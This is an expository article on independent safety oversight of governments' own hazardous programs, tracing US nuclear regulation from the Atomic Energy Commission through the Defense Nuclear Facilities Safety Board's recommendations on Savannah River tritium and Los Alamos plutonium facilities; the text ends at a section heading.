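# Independent safety oversight of governments' own classified hazardous programs

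## Why governments supervise their own dangerous work

Governments own and run some of the most hazardous facilities, including plants that make nuclear weapons, reactors that drive warships, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. A private company doing comparable work would normally need a safety authority's permission, have to admit inspectors, and risk a fine or closure for breaking the rules. State facilities are often exempt from that system. The department that runs the work may also write its safety rules, apply them, and decide whether it has followed them, which is called self-regulation. The alternative is independent oversight, in which a body that does not answer to the program's managers examines its safety. Several states have tried some form of it, mostly for nuclear work, and governments now face the same choice for advanced AI that they build or classify.

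The United States is a good example of how the state came to be both operator and safety authority, because it began with a single agency that did everything and took 28 years to break that agency up.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress transferred the program to a new five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by official historians of US nuclear regulation, describes the result as a virtual government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left no room for private commercial use and emphasized secrecy and making more weapons. With no private plants to license, a separate safety authority would have had little to do unless it regulated the government itself. Congress monitored the AEC through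 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives had a mandate, according to the trade journal Power Magazine, to make continuing studies of the AEC's activities. The committee could ask questions and write laws, but it did not license anything.

Officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, so in 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the technology to industry. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to continue the weapons program, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of commercial plants. Walker and Wellock judge that these three jobs proved incompatible inside one agency.

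The third job covered only civilian uses. The AEC's own plants needed no licence. A section of the U.S. Code, *Exclusions from license requirement*, exempts facilities that contractors build or operate for the Commission, and similarly exempts reactors that the Department of Defense acquires.

A 1956 dispute showed how the combination affected safety decisions, even in the AEC's civilian work. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns and that engineers then understood much less well than water-cooled reactors. The Lake Erie site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, privately told the Commission that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While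 the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts.

The Joint Committee asked for the panel's report. The AEC would share it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also refused the governor of Michigan's request, saying the report was an internal document. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the construction permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favor, conceded that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The reactor, later called Fermi 1, had a partial fuel meltdown in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody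 was hurt, and the accident alone does not show whether the panel's particular doubts were right.

The AEC appears to have cared about safety. Walker and Wellock say that it drafted its rules carefully and openly admitted that accidents could happen. But it had a deadline only for promoting nuclear power, and they say its officials found it easier to assume that someone would resolve the safety questions than that anyone would build the reactors.

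After the 1956 dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the agency in two but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. Congress settled for partial remedies in 1957. It wrote the expert panel into law, made the panel's reports on licence applications public, and required public hearings on every reactor application.

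### The split of 1974

By the early 1970s the AEC was in trouble for several reasons, including emergency cooling systems that had done badly in small-scale tests and a nuclear waste site in Kansas that it had announced before properly studying the geology. Critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. Safety critics had wanted licensing separated from the agency's other work for years, but the final push was partly about energy supply. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, he presumably hoped, do it faster.

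President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974. Two new agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The latter became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* removed the conflict of interest from civilian nuclear power but left it in place for military work. The act declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest, yet it moved the AEC's weapons and naval reactor divisions, along with its production work, to the development agency. The NRC would license only a few listed government facilities, chiefly demonstration power reactors and certain stores for high-level waste, and its powers did not limit the development agency's responsibility for the safety of its own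 sites.

In *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1998), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,500 Department of Energy (DOE) nuclear facilities at 34 sites in 13 states. GAO called DOE the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from outside regulation of both nuclear and worker safety.

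### The case for exemption

Four reasons come up again and again: secrecy, urgency, scarce expertise and military command. They are not equally good.

Secrecy was historically the first reason for governments to supervise their own dangerous work, and GAO traces the exemptions to it. A safety regulator has to know what is in a building, how much of it there is and what the operators do with it. Each extra person who knows could leak it, and public hearings would expose it more widely. The usual reply is that a government can vet inspectors just as it vets plant workers. Congress took that view in 1992, when it put the NRC and the federal workplace safety agency in charge of safety at two DOE-owned uranium enrichment plants, although the enrichment technology was classified. Secrecy also protects managers from embarrassment. After the scandals at US weapons plants in the 1980s, an advisory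 committee that DOE itself had set up and picked reported in 1995 that secrecy had served as a shield against public scrutiny. It called the widespread contamination and the immense cost of cleaning it up "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed".

The argument from urgency is that a country in an arms race cannot wait for permits. That may sometimes be true, but the race seldom ends. In 1946 it was for weapons, and by 1953 an AEC commissioner was warning of a "nuclear power race" for civilian reactors. If urgency justifies exemption, the people who feel it most also decide how much risk to accept, as happened on Lake Erie. Haste can also cause delay. Supporters of nuclear power in the 1950s accepted that a serious accident could set the industry back by years.

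The shortage of outside experts was at first a strong argument for self-supervision. In 1946 nearly everyone who understood reactors and bombs worked for the government, and a regulator would have had to hire from the program it was supposed to check. Even so, the AEC's part-time panel knew enough in 1956 to see what was missing from the breeder application, but it lacked the power to make its doubts count. The shortage eased as civilian nuclear power grew and the NRC trained a staff. By the 1990s the problem looked more like money. Rezendes (1998), in testimony for GAO, cited a 1995 NRC estimate that regulating DOE would take 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and an extra $150 million to $200 million a year.

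The argument from military command is probably the hardest of the four to answer. Warships and weapons are under a chain of command that ends with the president, and a civilian official who could withhold a licence might in effect keep a submarine in port. But most of the danger at a weapons plant comes from plutonium handling, stored waste and fire, which are industrial hazards rather than combat ones. The 1995 committee made roughly this distinction. It recommended outside regulation of essentially all safety at DOE sites, leaving DOE only nuclear explosive safety and, at least at first, the guarding of materials and sites. On that view, military command justifies a narrower exemption than the one in place at the time.

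In 1996 DOE endorsed a plan to phase out self-regulation over ten years, but the following year it chose a trial instead, in which the NRC would simulate regulation at a handful of sites. Rezendes told Congress that DOE had picked sites largely because their contractors were willing, and that managers at one, the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, volunteered because they were confident of a good result. The trial included no weapons plants and none of the three largest national laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

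In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), NRC chairman Greta Dicus reported that the trial had found no significant obstacle to regulating similar non-defence sites, and that DOE had considerably overestimated the cost of changing over. The NRC stood to gain authority from that conclusion, though Dicus said that it was not seeking the work. DOE disagreed and decided in 1999 not to go ahead. GAO's *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* (2002) found DOE's position unchanged. The trial did not include an American weapons plant, so it provides very little evidence about whether a licensing regulator could cope with one.

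More recently the boundary has shifted towards exemption. Under a program begun in 2025, DOE authorises certain new reactors as "test" reactors, without an NRC licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of nuclear regulation, objects to the program in *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy* and calls its legal basis dubious. The group acknowledges that any of these reactors producing commercial power would still need a licence, but says the NRC has agreed to a much narrower review.

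### Classification, clearance and need to know

Three rules control who may learn a government secret. The first is classification, in which an official decides that releasing the information would damage national security and marks it, in the United States as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Nuclear weapons design falls into a further category, Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official's decision. The second rule is clearance, in which the government investigates a person and approves them for a given level. The third is need to know, which means that even with a clearance, a person may learn a secret only if their work requires it.

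The need-to-know rule is often the main obstacle for a safety overseer. Even when inspectors hold every clearance, a program manager may say that they do not need a particular document for their work. If the manager's view prevails, the people being inspected decide what evidence the inspectors see.

The outsiders who normally expose bad practice run into the same rules:

- Courts may never see the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without any judge having read the report. When it became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and gave away little about the secret equipment on board.
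- Reporters have no clearance, and their sources risk prosecution. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.
- Members of Congress do not need a clearance, but their staff do, and staff do most of the reading. A legislator who learns of a hazard in a closed hearing generally cannot describe it to voters or ask an outside engineer about it.

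Officials can also withhold a document without classifying it. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a report on a commercial reactor simply because the report was internal.

### Kinds of overseer, and what to ask about them

Overseers of state programs come in four main kinds.

- A licensing regulator gives or refuses permission, and work may not start or continue without it. The NRC does this for civilian reactors.
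- An advisory board may investigate and recommend but cannot order or forbid. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board), which watches over US weapons sites, is the main example. DOE must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them.
- An internal regulator sits inside the ministry or department that runs the program but outside its line of command. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for its staff, who already work behind the same fence, but they and the program's managers share a minister.
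- A sister agency is another part of the same government, with a different mission, that sends inspectors. In 1996 the federal workplace safety agency spent six months on a simulated inspection of DOE's Argonne laboratory and found no serious problems.

An overseer's label, such as "regulator" or "adviser", only partly indicates how much it can do. A licensing regulator with no staff may achieve less than a well-informed adviser. Six questions give a better indication, and the NRC, as the 1974 Act set it up, is a standard for judging other overseers.

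1. Who appoints and removes the overseer? The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve five-year terms, and the Act names inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. That protection is weaker than it looks on paper: in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of them.
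2. What may it see? Commissioners have full access to all information relating to their duties. Those duties do not extend to weapons plants.
3. What can it stop? The NRC can refuse a licence, and no development agency sits above it to overrule the refusal, as the AEC's commissioners could overrule their safety staff.
4. Does it have its own experts? Congress gave the NRC a research office that can run or commission studies. It also told other federal agencies to supply research on request, the development agency included, so some of the regulator's knowledge could come from an organisation with reactors of its own to promote.
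5. What does it publish? Hearings on reactor applications are open, and so are the expert panel's reports on them. Dicus counted this as a point in favour of NRC regulation, since DOE's routine practices allowed less public scrutiny.
6. Who can starve it of money or members? The NRC needs three commissioners present to do business, so a president who leaves seats empty can bring it to a halt, as can a Senate that declines to fill them. Congress controls its budget. In 1999 Dicus told Congress that the agency's resources were at an all-time low after inflation and its staff at their lowest level in 20 years, and that taking on DOE's sites without new money would come at the expense of safety at civilian plants.

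## The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: origin, powers and record

The 1974 split left the nuclear weapons plants with the agency that ran them, and for another 14 years no outside body in the executive branch checked their safety. In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to do so. Its staff can enter most of the weapons complex, and the Board publishes much of what they find, but it can only advise.

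### The weapons plants in the 1980s

The complex had some 16 major installations in about a dozen states, most of them little changed since the late 1960s, according to Offenhauer's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the Board. For decades secrecy hid their condition, and the arms race gave managers a reason to put production first. In the 1980s the public began to learn of the consequences, particularly at four sites.

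- Hanford, in Washington State, made 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years. In 1986 DOE released about 19,000 pages of old records, from which local people learned that the site had sent large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s. Hanford's N Reactor had a graphite core, as the Chernobyl reactor did. DOE shut it for safety work in January 1987 and it never ran again.
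- Fernald, in Ohio, processed uranium. In late 1984 faulty filters let uranium dust escape, and neighbours then found out that uranium had reached nearby wells. They sued, and DOE settled in 1989 for $78 million.
- Savannah River, in South Carolina, ran reactors that made plutonium and tritium. In August 1988 operators who were restarting one of them pressed on after it behaved in ways they could not explain. That autumn Congress made public a contractor's memorandum from 1985, which listed 30 serious reactor incidents since 1957.
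- Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into warhead parts and had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. In October 1988 DOE closed its main plutonium processing building after radioactive material contaminated three people. FBI agents raided the plant the following June over suspected environmental crimes, four months before the Board's first chairman took office.

Outside reviewers had meanwhile been looking at how DOE supervised the private contractors that operate nearly all of these sites. GAO called for better safety oversight in 1981. After Chernobyl, DOE asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the national science academies, to examine its production reactors. Its committee reported in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on the contractors to identify safety problems, partly because their staff knew more than DOE's did. The committee recommended an outside overseer.

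By the time the Board started work, DOE had shut all its major production facilities for safety reasons. Offenhauer adds that the Cold War was winding down, which weakened the case for secrecy and made the public less willing to accept risks for the sake of production.

### Why Congress chose an adviser

By 1988 there was fairly wide agreement in Washington that the plants needed an outside overseer. The long argument over a bill from Senator John Glenn of Ohio was about how much power the overseer should have.

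Opponents of full regulation feared that it would delay weapons production. Nobody yet knew how many weapons the country would need after the Cold War, or how much production capacity it would take to make them, and a regulator that insisted on expensive upgrades could stop production altogether. Some policymakers said this would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Others doubted that an ordinary regulator could handle the technical problems of weapons work. Supporters of the bill could reply that the public would not keep tolerating the plants, and therefore the deterrent, unless somebody credible vouched for their safety.

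Congress settled on a board of experts with no enforcement power. To make the board's advice awkward to ignore, Congress required the Secretary of Energy to answer each recommendation publicly, in writing and by a deadline.

The main reason for keeping the Board weak soon became much less compelling. Production on the old scale ended for good in 1992, and the work shifted to dismantling weapons, storing surplus plutonium and cleaning up. Offenhauer judges that these tasks made the hazards worse, because production had stopped with radioactive material still in pipes, tanks and temporary packaging. Congress extended the Board's remit to weapons assembly and disassembly but kept its role advisory.

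### Members, remit and powers

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) reproduces the law with its later amendments. The president nominates five members, and the Senate confirms them to five-year terms. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, no more than three may belong to one party, and none may work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the president to draw on. Congress did not limit the grounds for dismissing a member, so Board members lack even the weak protection that NRC commissioners have on paper.

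The Board advises the Secretary of Energy on "adequate protection of public health and safety" at defense nuclear facilities, from design through operation to demolition. It reviews DOE's safety standards and how the sites apply them, investigates accidents and bad practices, and examines the design of new facilities before construction begins. Its remit covers about 100 facilities at ten sites.

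The Board has no role in the safety of atomic weapons themselves, so it does not review warhead designs, although it may see any weapons information its other work requires. That matters most at the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians handle high explosives and plutonium together and the danger depends heavily on the weapon's design. Congress also excluded naval reactor work and the transport of nuclear explosives and materials. The transport exclusion evidently does not cover every movement inside a site, because the Board's most recent recommendation, issued in January 2024, dealt with trucks carrying radioactive material around Los Alamos. The Board had found that the laboratory was not analysing accidents such as a vehicle going over a cliff.

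DOE must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. Congress strengthened the wording from "ready access" in December 2019 and added that access does not depend on how hazardous DOE considers a facility to be, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. The Secretary can now deny information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. The second ground is again the need-to-know rule, which DOE applies. If DOE denies a written request, however, it must say so in writing, and both DOE and the Board must report such denials to the defense committees of Congress twice a year.

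Contractors run the sites, but they have to give the Board access only as far as their contracts provide for it or they otherwise consent. DOE can close this gap by writing the duty into every contract. The Board can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

Two other powers probably matter more from day to day. The Board may set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary, including for classified information. These are the only orders it can give DOE, and they can require an explanation but not a change. It may also station its own inspectors at any site, and has done so at Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. They watch the work, and the Board publishes their weekly reports online.

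The Board is an agency of about 110 people. Congress first capped its staff at 100, raised the cap to 150 in 1991 and later cut it to 130, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

Congress expressly denied the Board any power to stop construction, the stage at which a safety reviewer might have the most influence. An action of the Board, or a failure to act, "may not delay or prevent" the Secretary's construction of a facility.

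### A recommendation from draft to closure

A formal recommendation is the Board's strongest tool. The law sets a timetable for each stage.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Board sends the Secretary a draft with its supporting analysis | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The Secretary comments on the draft | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| The Board sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | Promptly, with 30 days for public comment |
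| The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| The Secretary sends a plan for carrying out the accepted parts | 90 days from publication of the final decision, plus 45 more on notice to Congress |
| DOE completes the plan | One year, or a report to Congress that explains the delay |

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation at once, these periods add up to about 530 days, or 620 with the two 45-day extensions, though large repairs take much longer.

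Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It lets DOE correct errors, and also press for softer wording before the public knows a recommendation is coming. The Board must later publish the Secretary's correspondence along with the final text, except for anything classified, so readers can in principle see what DOE asked for.

To refuse a recommendation, the Secretary must first give written reasons and publish them. The Board then reaffirms or revises the recommendation, with no deadline. The Secretary must make a final decision within 30 days of hearing from the Board. A Secretary who still refuses publishes the reasoning and sends a report to six congressional committees, which ends the formal process. Congress may hold a hearing, change the law or withhold money, but it does not have to act.

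The Secretary can also decline to carry out a recommendation after accepting it, if the budget makes the work impracticable or the work would interfere with keeping the required number of weapons in the stockpile. The Secretary then reports this to the president and the committees.

When a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat, the Board sends it to the president and the Secretary at the same time. The Secretary offers an opinion, and the president decides. The law sets no deadline for that decision.

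The statute also has no procedure for closing a recommendation. In practice, the Board keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied, which can be many years after DOE has declared the matter settled.

### What the advice achieved

The Board has issued about 60 recommendations since 1990. Offenhauer found that the Secretary of Energy accepted every recommendation made in the Board's first two decades and drew up a plan for each.

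That is a better record than most advisory bodies have, and some of the changes were large. In 1994 the Board warned about the plutonium and other material that DOE had left in unstable forms when production stopped, and DOE agreed to a program to stabilise and repackage it. In 1995 the Board pressed DOE to manage safety the same way across the complex. DOE adopted Integrated Safety Management, under which a contractor defines each job, analyses its hazards and sets the controls before work starts, then applies what it learns to the next job.

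DOE's acceptance of a recommendation only means that it agreed to act. The plutonium program fell so far behind that the Board issued a new recommendation on the same subject in 2000. The acceptance rate also depends on what the Board asks for, and because DOE can refuse, the Board has a reason to avoid requests it expects DOE to reject. The number of accidents prevented by the Board's advice is even harder to determine. The Board must assess the safety improvements resulting from its own work in its annual report to Congress, so the regular evidence of its effect comes from an interested party.

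The Board does most of its work without issuing recommendations. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review of the agency's management, counts 20 letters with technical reports in the 2024 fiscal year, ten of which required DOE to respond. One concerned a plutonium plant under construction at Savannah River. Its designers had assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and leave before receiving any dose. The Board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption and asked for an explanation. Such questions are cheaper to address during design than after construction.

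DOE typically gives the Board more than 3,000 documents a year, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a presentation by a DOE official (Sosson, 2026).

### Recommendation 2019-2: the tritium facilities

In 2019 DOE rejected a Board recommendation outright. Savannah River Site Watch, a local campaign group, said this was the first such refusal, which is consistent with the earlier record. Accounts that say DOE has accepted every Board recommendation predate this refusal.

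The case concerned tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive yield of thermonuclear weapons. Half of any quantity decays in about 12 years, so Savannah River has to keep replenishing the stockpile. According to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, the Board feared that a fire, an explosion or a falling crane could spread the gas across the site and overwhelm the emergency crews. On June 11, 2019, the Board asked DOE to take early measures to protect people near the buildings, adopt lasting controls to prevent or limit a release, and check whether the site could respond to a release and treat the casualties.

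The answer came 91 days later. The Board had addressed its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, Rick Perry, but he asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty to reply. She was the administrator of NNSA, which runs the weapons program, so the official responsible for producing the tritium decided whether the safety advice about it had merit. In her letter, published in the Federal Register (Department of Energy, 2019), she argued, without dismissing the hazard, that work already under way at the site dealt with the Board's concerns, and that a formal response would duplicate this work and take effort away from it.

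The Board accepted DOE's offer of a briefing, which took place on October 28, and voted on whether to reaffirm its recommendation. Its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted no, according to the voting record, DNFSB's *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter* (2019). The other two members voted yes, and the Board reaffirmed the recommendation on December 5. Gordon-Hagerty rejected it again on January 3, 2020, one day before the deadline. ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Again Rejects DNFSB Tritium Recommendation* quotes her as concluding that NNSA was "providing adequate protection to the public and the workers".

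DOE set out its full reasoning in a report to Congress that June. It said that the existing safety analysis contained appropriate controls, that a stronger analysis was nearly complete, and that a planned new building, designed to withstand earthquakes, would replace an ageing one. The Board's staff had meanwhile assessed the improvements NNSA was offering, and Savannah River Site Watch (2020) describes their report as critical of the steps taken so far.

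The Board thought that DOE was contesting its authority, but DOE denied this and said it disagreed with the Board's analysis. The Board had some reason for its suspicion, because a 2018 DOE order had narrowed its access and its role in protecting workers on site. Those workers are the people most likely to breathe the gas in a tritium release. Congress sided with the Board on the question of its authority. In December 2019, two weeks after the reaffirmation, it added the health and safety of employees and contractors to the Board's mission. DOE still refused a second time two weeks later.

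The public letters do not settle the technical question of whether the tritium buildings were safe enough, and one of the three Board members evidently found DOE's case persuasive. The episode did show that DOE could refuse a recommendation with two letters, a notice in the Federal Register and a report to Congress. A copy of the Board's page on the case, DNFSB's *Safety of the Savannah River Tritium Facilities* (2019), still listed the recommendation as open in May 2025. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) notes that the Board was still reviewing the site's plans for a tritium emergency, and Sosson's presentation of April 2026 lists the recommendation among current safety priorities.

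### The Board's own management

By the time of the tritium dispute, the Board had internal problems. It had hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies how government agencies work, to review it in 2018. The NRC's inspector general, who also serves as the Board's, reviewed it separately that year. Both reviews found the agency in poor shape and traced much of the problem to what GAO summarises as "a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among Board members". Staff and Board members had also lost confidence in each other. The agency's employee engagement score was about 39 out of 100 in 2017.

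The feud probably weakened the Board's oversight as well as staff morale. The Board issued no formal recommendations from 2016 to 2018, although the gap alone does not prove that the feud was responsible. An adviser's influence also depends almost entirely on its reputation for good judgment, and when board members argue in public, DOE can more easily say that the experts are divided.

The Board responded by cutting back on written votes in favour of discussion, publishing members' comments when it did vote in writing, and appointing an executive director to take over daily management, as Congress had required. The first director resigned in August 2022, and the Board took 16 months to find another. GAO concluded in September 2025 that the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from outside reviewers. The engagement score had risen to 70 by 2024.

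GAO still found that nearly 60 percent of the Board's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024. It also found that the Board's staffing plan had taken 18 months to write and did not say who would carry it out or by when. The Board agreed to fix this. Congress had limited members' terms so that quarrelsome ones would leave, but they left faster than new members arrived, and by January 2025 the Board no longer had a quorum.

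### DOE's internal checks

The Board oversees the Department of Energy (DOE), which already has its own safety rules and inspectors. The most important rule is 10 CFR 830, the federal regulation on nuclear safety management. Under this rule, a contractor must assign its facility a hazard category based on how far harm from an accident could reach. For all but the least hazardous facilities, the contractor must then write a safety basis, which contains an analysis of what could go wrong and the controls that must stay in place. DOE reviews the safety basis and must approve it before a new facility can start operating. The contractor must update it every year. If someone discovers that the analysis may be wrong, the contractor must put the facility in a safe condition and tell DOE.

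On paper, DOE's approval of a safety basis resembles licensing, and DOE can also fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. But the officials who give that approval generally belong to the same line of management that needs the facility's output, so the department is both the contractor's customer and its regulator.

To offset this, DOE created the Office of Enterprise Assessments in 2014. The office inspected sites, published its findings and investigated violations, and it had no responsibility for running the plants. Of the types of overseer, it most resembled an internal regulator. Because it did not approve safety bases, however, it could criticise a decision to operate but could not withhold approval. Its director and the program's managers also both answered to the Secretary. DOE officials told GAO in 2025 that the whole department was restructuring and that a robust safety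 framework remained essential during the process.

The Board measures DOE against 10 CFR 830, so when DOE proposed to revise the rule, the Board responded with Recommendation 2020-1. It urged DOE to keep several requirements firm and to deal with ageing buildings. The Secretary accepted the recommendation in 2021.

### The case for a licensing regulator

Critics of this system want an outside body to give or refuse permission. Their basic complaint is that the Secretary both runs and regulates the defense nuclear facilities. Congress has never separated these roles, and the mission statement it added to the Board's law in 2013 describes the Secretary as "operator and regulator."

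Licensing would also put the burden of proof on the applicant, who would have to show that a plant is safe enough before it could run. Without licensing, the Board has to find a problem, show that it is serious and persuade the Secretary, and the plant can keep operating in the meantime. In the tritium case, uncertainty about the hazard therefore favoured continued operation.

The NRC's trial of the late 1990s did not settle the issue. It covered the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge and a pool for spent reactor fuel at Savannah River, the closest it came to weapons work. The NRC's findings were favourable, but DOE replied that the trial had left practical questions open, such as whether the department or its contractor should hold the licence, and that the benefits did not justify the expense of changing over.

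A law of November 1997 also gave the Board a year to compare its own work with regulation by the NRC and to list which defense facilities, if any, should move to an outside regulator. In 1998 the Board advised against moving the weapons facilities. It had an obvious interest in that answer, since a licensing regulator might have replaced it, but its argument still deserves some weight. An adviser can raise any hazard its engineers notice without having to show that somebody broke a rule, and the two sides can talk without preparing for litigation.

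Old buildings are another difficulty, because many weapons facilities predate modern standards and could not meet them without years of reconstruction. A regulator would have to close them or grant exemptions, and granting many exemptions would leave the present system largely unchanged while adding paperwork.

The strongest objection to letting a safety regulator close a weapons plant is that the country often has only one plant for a given task. Pantex is the only place where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons, and Savannah River is the only one that refills their tritium. If the NRC closes a commercial reactor, other power stations can usually make up the difference, but nothing could replace Pantex. This is a good reason to let someone overrule the regulator in an emergency, but not a reason to give that power to the department that runs the plant. A law could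 let the regulator refuse permission to operate and allow only the president to overrule it, who would have to sign the override and give reasons to Congress. The Board's statute already requires it to report imminent threats to the president, so the president's involvement would not be new to the weapons program.

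## Los Alamos: what advice achieved at one plutonium facility

Plutonium Facility 4 (PF-4) is a two-storey concrete building at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Technicians there melt, cast and machine plutonium into pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, and cut up old pits to see how they are ageing. They also handle plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off enough heat to power spacecraft. DOE has no other building that can process large amounts of plutonium in so many forms. The Board has been pressing for changes at PF-4 for more than 20 years.

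PF-4 has two main hazards. One is a criticality accident, an accidental chain reaction. If too much plutonium comes together, or if water or a human body reflects neutrons back into it, the plutonium can give off a burst of radiation that kills people nearby. Such accidents have killed nearly two dozen people over the last half-century, according to *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. The other hazard, which is greater for the public, is an earthquake followed by a fire. The fire could carry fine plutonium particles out of the building, and people who breathed them in would have a higher lifetime risk of cancer. About 20,000 people live within ten miles of the laboratory.

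### The earthquake recommendation

In December 2008 DOE's field office at Los Alamos approved a new safety basis for PF-4, the first major update in 12 years. The laboratory's analysts had studied 20 accidents that could seriously expose the public, calculating the dose to a hypothetical person at the worst spot outside the site. They found that safety controls would keep this dose below 25 rem in 19 of the accidents. DOE uses 25 rem as a benchmark for whether controls are strong enough, and it is roughly what a Los Alamos resident receives from all ordinary sources in 30 years. For the twentieth accident, a fire after an earthquake, the analysts calculated more than 2,000 rem.

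The field office approved the safety basis anyway. It reasoned that such an earthquake would happen less than once in a thousand years and that planned improvements would stop a fire from spreading. The main improvement was stronger stands for some of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected formally in October 2009. Its *Recommendation 2009-2 to the Secretary of Energy* (2009) argued that the laboratory was relying on upgrades that were years away, and that fires could start even if the gloveboxes stayed upright. It asked for immediate steps to reduce the dose and for a sound long-term strategy. One option it suggested was active confinement, in which a ventilation system keeps running after an earthquake and draws contaminated air through filters. Passive confinement relies instead on the walls and doors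 to hold the plutonium in.

The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation in February 2010. By July, according to its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2009-2* (2010), staff had removed more than 11 tons of combustible material, fitted 195 heat-resistant filters and repackaged some of the plutonium-238. They later added fire-rated containers and switches that cut the power in an earthquake.

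DOE refused to stop the most hazardous work. Three kinds of material, including molten plutonium, accounted for 11 percent of the plutonium in the calculation but 85 percent of the dose. Stopping the processes involving them would have brought the dose close to 25 rem. DOE decided that the harm to the weapons program outweighed the benefit, given how unlikely the accident was and how many other fixes were on the way.

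The calculated dose then changed repeatedly, sometimes because of repairs but often because analysts changed their assumptions.

| Date | Who calculated it | Dose (rem) | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Laboratory | Over 2,000 | Assumed the equivalent of five tonnes of molten plutonium, far more than PF-4 can melt at once |
| December 2009 | Laboratory | 189 | More realistic mix of materials |
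| June 2011 | NNSA | 2,100 | New earthquake data suggested that the building could partly collapse |
| October 2011 | NNSA | 143 | Structural repairs |
| October 2011 | Laboratory, in a new safety basis | 23 | Lower estimates of how much plutonium would burn, escape and reach people's lungs |
| June 2012 | Board | Over 100 | More cautious assumptions about the same accident |

The 23 rem figure was just below the benchmark, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2012) did not believe it. The laboratory had calculated that 18 percent of the airborne plutonium would leak out in a combined spill and fire, but had used 5 percent for the spill. It had also assumed that plasterboard walls would survive an earthquake they were not built to withstand, and that only a tenth of the finest plutonium-238 powder released in a fire would be small enough to breathe in. The Board's staff thought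 all of that powder would be small enough.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked for a response within 30 days. NNSA took 140 days, according to the list of letters in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2009-2, Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* (2017). A later approved analysis, which the Board also examined, still estimated the dose at 24.2 rem, just under the benchmark.

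### DOE's defence, and the ventilation that never came

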